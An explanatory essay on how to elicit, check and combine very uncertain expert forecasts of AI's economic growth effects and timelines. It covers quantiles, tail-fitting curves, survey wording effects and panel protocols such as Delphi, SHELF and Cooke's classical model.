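# Eliciting and combining deeply uncertain forecasts of AI's impact, and deciding what to do with them

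## What is being forecast, and why the most likely outcome is not enough

Forecasts of the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) put probabilities on how much and how soon AI will change the economy, and on how fast AI will improve once it does much of the work of building its successors. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have made forecasts that differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published growth scenarios. In the lowest, based on the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12% a year to output, too little for anyone to notice. In the highest, based on the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, so the world economy would grow more in one year than it now does in ten.

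Forecasters can't estimate these probabilities by counting past cases, because there are hardly any; the industrial revolution, for example, happened only once. The probabilities have to come from people. A forecaster can state them directly or guess the inputs to a model that calculates them. Elicitation is any procedure that turns a person's beliefs into probabilities.

### The quantities

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy or society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Forecasters make this loose definition more precise in different ways. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Others set their threshold by what AI can do, regardless of how it is used. The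 choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a survey of AI researchers whose central estimates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

The growth multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the economy's yearly growth rate over a stated baseline. Tenfold on a baseline of 3% is 30%. Most people find doubling times easier to picture than growth rates, and the conversion is short. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in

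*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. The baseline has to travel with the multiplier, since 30% growth is tenfold on 3% but more than fourteenfold on the 2.07% that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes as the historical trend. It is also easy to mistake a forecast of the level of output for a forecast of its growth. One of the scenarios in that comparison, from Goldman Sachs, has the world economy 7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. That sounds like a lot. It comes to about 0.7 percentage points a year, or a multiplier of 1.3.

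Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one, and forecasters usually give it as the time between two milestones. Tom Davidson, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, chose the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate all of them. These milestones describe what AI could do, so they track capabilities takeoff. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes this from impact takeoff, which depends much more on decisions about deployment and on bottlenecks elsewhere. AI could therefore pass the milestones quickly while the growth multiplier stayed near 1, at least for a while.

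The AI progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an example: if a company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. They use the multiplier to convert human research time into calendar time. Their central guess was that people working without AI help would need about four years to get from an AI that outdoes the best programmers to one that outdoes the best AI researchers, with a 15% chance that there is no gap between the two. In their simulation, the multiplier rose from 5 to 25 along the way, which cut the time to about 0.3 years.

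*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current AI-driven speedup at 1.7, based on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. According to the update, METR put the AI company Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

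The 1.7 is not directly comparable with the 5 and the 25, because it measures overall progress, including the part that comes from buying more computing power, whereas *Takeoff Forecast* counts only better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take for AI to double overall progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) AI help speeds up algorithmic progress but doesn't change the supply of computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour gets a boost, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to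 about ten times by now. AI could therefore make a company's researchers ten times as productive while only doubling its overall pace of progress.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 3% baseline and believes the following. (The numbers are invented, and whether a tenfold multiplier deserves 5% or far less is something economists dispute.)

| Growth multiplier | Probability | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
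|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 75% | 3.6% | 20 years | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 6% | 12 years | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5% | 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

The first two columns are a probability distribution: a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Its mode is the single most likely outcome, 1.2, and someone who reports only that is giving a modal forecast. A quantile is the value that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability, so that the outcome exceeds the 90th percentile one time in ten. The median is the 50th percentile. Here it is also 1.2. The mean weights every outcome by its probability:

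0.75 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.8

The tails are the unlikely, extreme outcomes at either end. In this distribution, only the tenfold case really counts as a tail.

The small gap between 1.2 and 1.8 becomes important once growth compounds. Mean output after 25 years is 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.20 × 4.3 + 0.05 × 706, or about 38 times today's, and the tenfold case supplies 93% of it. No row of the table ends near 38, and compounding the mean growth rate of 5.4% gives only 3.7. If the forecaster moves another five points of probability from the first row to the last, the mean rises to 73 while the mode and the median stay the same.

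Forecasters often summarize a distribution by its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which for this table are 1.2, 1.2 and 2. That range excludes the outcome that accounts for nearly all of the mean.

(The 93% does lean on an assumption, which is that 30% growth goes on for a quarter of a century. If it lasted ten years and then fell back to 3%, output would end at about 21 times today's, the mean would drop below 4, and the tenfold case would supply 29% of it. A forecast of a growth rate is not much use without a statement of how long the rate lasts.)

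### A real forecast

Kokotajlo publishes his probability distribution for the arrival of AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. As Ord reported it in March 2026, the distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but someone who plans only for it is planning for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

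This skewed shape is typical. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's distribution for when AI could take over all of an AI company's coding had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is only five years before it. The long tail therefore holds the slow outcomes, unlike in the growth example, where it held the dramatic ones. Here the dramatic outcomes are close together at the short end, where a reader can easily miss them. Dates may also not have a mean, because any chance that the event never happens makes the average wait infinite, which is a good reason to report them as quantiles.

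Mixing up the mode and the median has already caused public confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI surpasses humans in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then they had built a new model, and several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output at its median settings, then reported that the experts had pushed back the date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The figure on the new model's website, which the newspapers took for Kokotajlo's view, came from Lifland's settings. Both medians did move later, but the newspapers had compared different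 statistics and, in part, different people's forecasts.

The shape of Kokotajlo's March distribution is still useful, but its dates are outdated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved the group's medians for expert-level AI earlier by about a year and a half. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also found that, less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had put less than 4% on AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, that unlikely outcome happened.

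### Uncertainty and disagreement

Two different panels of forecasters can produce the table above when their probabilities are averaged. In the first, twenty forecasters each hold exactly the beliefs in the table. In the second, twenty forecasters are each certain of one outcome: fifteen expect a multiplier of 1.2, four expect 2, and one expects 10. Both panels average to 75%, 20% and 5%.

The variance, a standard measure of spread, splits accordingly:

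total variance = average variance within each forecaster's distribution + variance between the forecasters' means

The total is 3.64 for both panels, but in the first it comes entirely from each member's own uncertainty, and in the second entirely from disagreement between members. The first panel has no outlier to question. At least five members of the second panel are wrong, and it would be worth an afternoon to find out what the one member who predicts tenfold growth knows or has misunderstood.

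Real panels often combine disagreement between forecasters with uncertainty within each forecast. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but each distribution was wide enough to overlap a good deal with the others. When central estimates are close together, that is weak evidence that any of the forecasters is sure. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that economists' overall forecasts for the economy clustered fairly tightly, but that the range widened once the economists had to assume rapid AI progress.

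Planners call uncertainty deep when it goes beyond a wide distribution of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. All three problems apply to AI's impact. The choice of how to value outcomes affects the calculation as much as the model and the probabilities do. Suppose a planner counts how many times output doubles, on the view that a second doubling does people no more good than the first. In the 25-year example, the tenfold case then supplies 26% of the expected total, down from 93% in the earlier calculation, even though the probabilities are the same.

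The textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility, which means scoring every outcome, weighting the scores by probability, and taking the action with the highest total. This requires a single probability distribution and a single scale of value. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes an applied literature that developed for cases where planners have neither.

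Two practical questions remain. The first is how to get people to report the tails of their distributions honestly. Hardly anyone has practice in telling a 5% chance of something unprecedented from a 1% chance, and in the example above this difference would dominate the mean. The second is how to act on a distribution that nobody fully trusts. Ord wants planners to take the whole spread seriously, and RAND warns against any method that requires predicting the future before recommending anything. But a government still has to set this year's budget, and the modal forecast will be the easiest one to use.

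## Asking one expert for a very wide distribution

Suppose an interviewer asks an economist for probabilities for how fast the economy will grow around the middle of the century. The interviewer has to decide what quantity to ask about and what form the answers should take, keep the range from being too narrow, fit a curve to the answers, and check that the answers are consistent. Careless choices can change the economist's stated chance of extreme growth a hundredfold even if her beliefs stay the same.

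### Choosing the quantity

The interviewer can ask about the yearly growth rate, the growth multiplier, the doubling time, or the level of output in some future year. Quantiles for any one of these convert into quantiles for the others. Suppose the economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for yearly growth are 1%, 3.5% and 7%. If growth holds steady, these correspond to output of 1.3, 2.4 and 5.4 times today's after 25 years, or to doubling times of about 70, 20 and 10 years. Faster growth means a shorter doubling time, so the 90th percentile for growth is the 10th percentile for doubling time. Means don't convert this way, as the earlier 25-year example showed.

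The expert can answer in whatever unit she finds natural, as long as she gives quantiles. The interviewer can then read her answers back in another unit to catch mistakes. For example, someone who was comfortable with 7% annual growth may hesitate on hearing that the economy would double every ten years.

Growth rates and doubling times stop being interchangeable when growth is zero or negative, because an economy that isn't growing never doubles. The choice of scale can also limit what an expert can express. On a plain slider from 0% to 30%, the range from 0% to 5%, where most forecasts lie, takes up only a sixth of the line, but a slider that stops at 10% leaves no way to forecast 30%. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 3% is as far from 6% as 15% is from 30%. That suits a quantity that AI might multiply by ten, but the scale can't show zero or negative growth.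 One solution is to first ask for the chance that output stagnates or shrinks, then use the logarithmic scale for the rest.

The question should also be precise enough that someone could look up the answer later. "Growth above 30%" could mean growth in any single year or average growth over five years, and the first is much more likely. The question should name the country, the official statistic, the adjustment for inflation, and the start and end dates. It also needs a rule for what happens if the statistic stops existing, for example because there is no human economy left to measure. It's better to ask for the probability of that extreme outcome separately than to have the expert include it in a growth rate.

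Forecasts of what AI can do need the same care. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

A question can be badly worded even when the event it asks about is well defined. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The average for the rapid scenario was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that a share of panelists isn't a probability.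 An expert who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" thinks there is no chance that it will be the most popular choice, because one of the other two scenarios must get at least half of the remaining 77%. The Institute has since corrected its wording. It could have avoided the problem by asking for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice.

Testing questions beforehand helps. AI Impacts, the research group behind the work by Grace and colleagues, had trial respondents say aloud what they took each question to mean, according to the *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers. Some misunderstandings still got through. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed with half as much of some input, such as funding, so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected a misreading. An interviewer who gets either answer should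 ask how the expert understood the question.

The remaining choice is whether to ask for an unconditional forecast or one that assumes some scenario comes true. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot of conditional forecasting. In it, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments) predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions and how that would affect society. Conditional questions separate a forecaster's beliefs about AI from her beliefs about the economy.

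Conditional forecasts may also change less over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) moved 13 years earlier. But the median chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of such machines was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. People like round numbers, so a median of exactly 20% could hide small shifts. Even so, researchers had apparently changed their forecasts of when the machines would arrive while hardly changing their forecasts of what would follow. An economist should give both kinds of forecast, partly because the interviewer can then check them against each other.

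### Choosing the form of the answers

When asking for quantiles, the interviewer sets the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. For example, the interviewer might ask for a growth rate that the expert thinks actual growth has a one in ten chance of exceeding. She can go as high as she likes, without any hint of what counts as high. But the ranges this format produces are usually too narrow.

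With fixed thresholds, the interviewer supplies the values and the expert gives the probabilities: "What is the chance that growth averages more than 10%? More than 30%?" This format suits the far tail because it covers extreme outcomes directly. However, it doesn't distinguish between outcomes beyond the last threshold, and the choice of thresholds can influence the answers. An expert asked about 30% growth may conclude that sensible people take it seriously.

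The interviewer can also lay out bins for growth, such as "0% to 2%" and "above 30%", and give the expert twenty chips to distribute among them, each worth 5%. The expert can see the whole distribution and move chips until it looks right, which many people find easier than naming percentiles. But an expert who believes there is a 1% chance of growth above 30% has to put either 0% or 5% in that bin. Using a hundred chips fixes this, but placing them is more tedious.

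Asking for probabilities in bins tends to widen the distribution. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found in 2010 that people gave better-calibrated ranges when they had to put a probability on every interval across the full span of possible answers, probably because they could no longer ignore most of that span. Some of the extra width may be artificial, though, because people lean towards equal probabilities for whatever categories they are given, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen had shown a few years earlier. An interviewer who splits "above 10%" into "10% to 30%" and "above 30%" will therefore tend to raise the total probability of growth above 10%, even though the expert has learned nothing new.

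These formats work well together. The interviewer can use quantiles for the middle of the distribution and thresholds for the far tail, then show the result as chips so that the expert can object to it.

Whatever the format, the usual advice is to ask for the extremes before the middle because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. If the economist first says 3.5%, she will probably reach her 90th percentile by raising that number until it seems plausible, and she'll stop too low. If she first describes the fastest growth she thinks barely possible, and how it might come about, she comes down to the 90th percentile from above. The interviewer does the same at the low end and asks for the median last.

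### Overconfidence and anchors

The standard test of stated ranges is the hit rate, the share of true values that fall inside them. A well-calibrated person's 80% ranges should have a hit rate of 80%, but most people's hit rates are far below their stated confidence. In experiments that began in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. Only about 57% of the true values fell inside. After the students learned how poorly they had done, the hit rate rose to around 80%, which still meant about ten times as many misses as there should have been. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. People did better when they answered a separate question about each end of the range than when they gave both ends at once.

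If a similar factor applied to the economist, her 80% range of 1% to 7% would be 40% as wide as it should be, and the corrected range would run from about −3% to 12%. Nobody should apply this correction mechanically, because the experiments used questions with known answers and nobody can yet compute a hit rate for forecasts of growth in 2050. But the experiments do justify some pressure from the interviewer to consider more extreme outcomes. The interviewer can tell the expert that it is now 2050 and growth has averaged 15% for five years, then ask her what happened. If she can tell a plausible story within a minute, her 90th percentile was probably too low. The interviewer can test the low end of her range the same way, with a long stagnation.

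A range can also be in the wrong place. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. These results show the direction of the errors but not how often outcomes fell outside people's stated ranges, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters were overconfident or just wrong in a way that their ranges allowed for.

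An expert can anchor on things other than her own first guess. A chart of past growth on the same screen gives her a base rate, which she needs, but also pulls her towards 2% or 3%. Worked examples can also anchor her. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues describe, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower than other respondents' by a factor of almost a million.

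AI Impacts gives several reasons not to conclude that ordinary percentage answers are worthless. As far as it knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and it isn't obvious that the tiny numbers were better. Someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines also gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe than those who hadn't.

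These are decent reasons to trust a median answer of 5%, but much weaker reasons to trust an answer of 1%. AI Impacts concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers in its own surveys might really stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and the interesting disagreements over explosive growth are at about 1%. Asking in stages is safer because it avoids very small numbers. The interviewer asks for the chance that growth exceeds 10%, and then for the chance that it exceeds 30% *if* it exceeds 10%. An expert who answers 5% and 10% has given growth above 30% a probability of 0.5% without having to judge such a small probability directly.

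### How wording changed the answers of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, 15% of the people they contacted. The survey included an unusually large test of how format and wording affect forecasts about AI. The forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still useful because the team assigned formats at random, so differences between the groups must come from the questions.

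Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (a quantile format). The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years (a threshold format). The milestone also had two versions. High-level machine intelligence was about *tasks*, while full automation of labour required that, for every *occupation*, someone could build a machine to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

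Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers, before any curve fitting:

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a fixed number of years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

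In the "all tasks" row, the people who gave years put even odds at 20 years. The people who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and reached even odds at 40 years. After curve fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues found even odds at 17 years in the quantile format and 34 in the threshold format. Their earlier surveys showed the same pattern. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced the widely quoted year of 2047.

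The threshold answers also show how a format can miss a tail. The median respondent gave "all tasks" a 50% chance within 40 years, and the remaining 50% could lie anywhere from year 41 to never. The quantile format is risky because people can type anything. A few people entered gigantic numbers, so the mean number of years until even odds on "all occupations" was about 784,000, while the median was 70. An interviewer would have asked those people what they meant.

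The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The pooled forecasts mentioned earlier were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap, because both definitions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". And if an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later at all. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a gap in the 2016 survey too, with forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

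Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking hard about a job like surgery may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and others may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

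Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But random samples of the same population gave answers almost seventy years apart to what is arguably one question, which is reason to be careful about relying on either date. The choice of date matters for growth in particular, because a forecaster who starts from 2047 rather than 2116 will expect any boom within a generation. In practice, hardly anyone starts from 2116. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the survey and found that six gave only the earlier date, one gave both, and the rest gave neither. He pools the two questions, which produces a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

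With a single expert, it is better to ask both questions and have her explain the difference between her answers. She might have a good reason for it. If she doesn't, she usually realizes which answer she wants to change as she tries to explain it.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its FAQ still listed the results as coming soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports newer opinions, from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026. That panel's members and questions differ from those in the AI Impacts survey, so its results can't extend the series that Grace and colleagues began.

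### Fitting a curve

Three percentiles leave most of a distribution unspecified, so analysts usually draw a smooth curve through them. This curve can contradict the expert's beliefs, and she often never sees it.

Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero and has two adjustable parameters. Such a curve can match any two points exactly but will generally miss a third. Adamczewski found that when the fit was bad, the curve tended to pass through two of the points and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years. The fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand.

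The method of fitting made this worse. It minimised the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. In the middle, five points hardly matter. At 99%, they are the difference between a 1% chance of being wrong and a 6% chance. Adamczewski recommends the logarithmic loss instead,

loss = −Σ [ *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) ],

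where *p* is the probability the expert stated at each point and *q* is the fitted curve's value there. This loss grows very quickly when *q* gets close to 0 or 1 and *p* doesn't. It avoided the worst failures. He also used more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

None of this changed the survey's pooled curve much. More than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor, but most of the rest were fine. An interviewer with only one expert has no other fits to offset a poor one.

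No curve, however flexible, contains information about what lies beyond the outermost point. The economist's answers of 1%, 3.5% and 7% show how much this can matter. Here are three reasonable ways to extend them.

A *normal* curve is a symmetrical bell whose 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations below and above the middle. The economist's 80% range is six points wide, so the matching normal curve has a standard deviation of 6 / (2 × 1.28), or 2.34 points. When the curve is centred on her median, its 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.5% and 6.5%, both slightly different from hers.

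A *lognormal* curve, in which the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve, has a longer tail on the high side. If it passes through her median of 3.5% and her 90th percentile of 7%, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(7 / 3.5) / 1.28, or 0.54. This puts the 10th percentile at 1.75%, well above the 1% she gave, and rules out negative growth.

A *power-law* tail starts at her 90th percentile and leaves everything below it alone. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance that growth exceeds any higher value *x* is

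P(growth > *x*) = 0.10 × (7 / *x*)^1.5.

| Curve | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance of growth above 30% | Average growth in the top tenth of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3% | practically zero | 7.6% |
| Lognormal | 2.6% | 0.004% | 9.3% |
| Power-law tail | 5.9% | 1.1% | 21% |

The chance of growth above 10% differs by a factor of about twenty between the top and bottom rows. For growth above 30%, even the lognormal and the power law differ by a factor of about three hundred, and the normal curve's probability is so small that anyone who accepted it would dismiss all evidence of such growth until it happened. The economist said nothing to justify any of these numbers, so a report of "her" probability of explosive growth would reflect the analyst's choice of curve.

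(The power law has another awkward property. Under it, expected output after 25 years of steady growth is infinite, because ever more extreme growth rates contribute more to the average than their falling probability takes away. Anyone who wants a finite figure has to cap the growth rate somewhere, and the figure will then depend heavily on the cap.)

A cleverer curve doesn't solve this. The interviewer has to ask about the far tail directly, and the earlier questions in stages already did that: the economist gave a 5% chance of growth above 10%, and a 10% chance of exceeding 30% in that case, or 0.5% overall. Now there is something to fit. A power law that falls from 10% at a growth rate of 7% to 0.5% at 30% has the exponent

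ln(0.10 / 0.005) / ln(30 / 7) = 2.06,

and it implies a 4.8% chance of growth above 10%. She said 5%, so the curve describes her beliefs well over this stretch. If she had said 2%, then no single power law would do, and the analyst should just join up her points. The direct answers are still soft, for all the reasons that make small probabilities hard to state. But they are at least hers, and she can give reasons for them.

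### Checking the answers against each other

By now the economist has given an overall forecast and can be questioned about particular scenarios. The two have to agree, because the overall probability of any event is the average of its probabilities in the scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is:

P(growth > *x*) = Σ P(scenario) × P(growth > *x* in that scenario).

This holds as long as the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap. Suppose she divides the future into slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and answers as follows.

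| AI progress | Probability of scenario | Chance of growth above 10% in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 35% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Rapid | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.7% |

Her scenarios imply a 10.7% chance of growth above 10%, but when asked directly, she said 5%. The 10.7% also conflicts with her 90th percentile of 7%, because growth above 10% can't be more likely than growth above 7%, to which she gave only a 10% chance.

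Splitting the difference and writing down 8% would give her a number she has never endorsed and hide the mistake, which could be in any of three places. If her direct answer of 5% and her probability of rapid progress are both right, the chance of growth above 10% in the rapid scenario has to fall from 50% to about 22%, which would mean she doubts that AI can transform the economy quickly. If she is confident about both the 5% and the 50%, the probability of rapid progress can be only about 8%, which would mean she doubts that AI will progress quickly. Or she may decide that the scenarios are right and her overall forecast was too cautious, in which case the 5% becomes roughly 11% and her 90th percentile moves from 7% to somewhere above 10%.

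So the interviewer shows her the conflict without saying which number is wrong. Counts are easier to think about than percentages, so the interviewer might say, "Out of 1,000 futures, you put 200 in the rapid scenario, and growth passed 10% in 100 of those. It also passed 10% in 7 of the moderate ones. But earlier you said it would happen in 50 altogether. Which of these would you change?" She changes one or more and explains why, and the interviewer recalculates. It's worth keeping her original answers too, because the size and direction of the revision show how firmly she held them.

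The same check works for means but not for medians. If her median growth rates in the three scenarios are 2.5%, 4% and 10%, the overall median needn't equal their weighted average, but it must lie between 2.5% and 10%, so an overall median of 2% would be an error. Other odd answers are worth asking about, though they may not be errors. An economist who forecasts *lower* growth under rapid AI progress may have swapped two answers on the form, or she may think that rapid progress would bring a war.

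All of this is best done while the expert is still in the session. In an OECD project on what AI systems can do, Baret, Révai and colleagues asked experts to fill in a survey, discuss the results in an online meeting, and then revise their ratings. In the meetings, experts repeatedly explained how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better, but none of them went back to the survey to do it.

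## Running a panel and deciding whose judgment counts

Careful questioning can make an economist's forecast consistent but not correct. Another economist, just as consistent, may put ten times as much probability on explosive growth. Someone who consults both has to decide whether they should talk to each other, whether each should know what the other said, and whether one deserves more weight. In structured expert judgment, the analyst settles these questions beforehand in a fixed, documented protocol and then treats the panel's answers as data.

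### Four protocols

Researchers at RAND developed the *Delphi* method in the 1950s. Every expert reads the same briefing and answers alone, with written reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, without names, of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing or they have completed the planned rounds. The analyst then usually takes the median or an equally weighted average. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds take three to four months.

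Anonymity stops a famous or loud expert from swaying the others, but it also makes misunderstandings harder to clear up, because experts can't ask one another what they meant. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) cites reviews in which Delphi panels converged without necessarily getting closer to the truth. Revising estimates seems to help more when experts see one another's reasons as well as the numbers.

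The *Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, brings the experts together with a facilitator. Each expert first writes down a distribution privately. The facilitator then shows all the distributions to the group and asks people to explain the differences. The group then agrees on one distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, even if no expert personally believes it. SHELF uses no numerical weights, so each expert's influence depends on how well she persuades the others, which an outsider can't check or repeat. In principle, an impartial observer would assign some probability to tenfold growth if one panelist expected it, but a tired group could easily leave it out.

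*IDEA* stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts answer privately, see everyone's answers, and discuss them with a facilitator, online or in person. They then answer again, this time strictly anonymously, so an expert can change her mind, or refuse to, without embarrassment. Nobody tries to reach a consensus. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically and can choose the weights.

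In Cooke's classical model, experts may discuss what the questions mean, but each answers individually. They also take a test, and their scores determine how much weight their answers get.

| Protocol | Discussion | Anonymity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, through the facilitator | Throughout | Usually equal |
| SHELF | Face to face, after private judgments | None within the group | None; the group agrees on one distribution |
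| IDEA | Between two private rounds | For the second answers | The analyst chooses |
| Cooke | Beforehand, to clarify the questions | Reports usually don't link names to answers | From test scores |

Discussion probably makes forecasts more accurate. Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants between them answered 155 questions about world events. Most of those who changed their answers after discussion moved closer to what happened, and participants who commented and shared more material were more accurate. But no control group answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. The most active participants may also have been more accurate because they were more diligent to begin with.

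### How Cooke's scoring works

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, to which the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't. The best seed questions are forecasts that cover the same subject as the target questions and resolve shortly after the session. An AI panel could forecast data-centre spending next quarter or the top score on some benchmark at the end of the year. General-knowledge questions are not a suitable substitute. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that experts answer them no better than anyone else, and that their scores on such questions don't predict how well they do in their field. Most studies have used about ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more.

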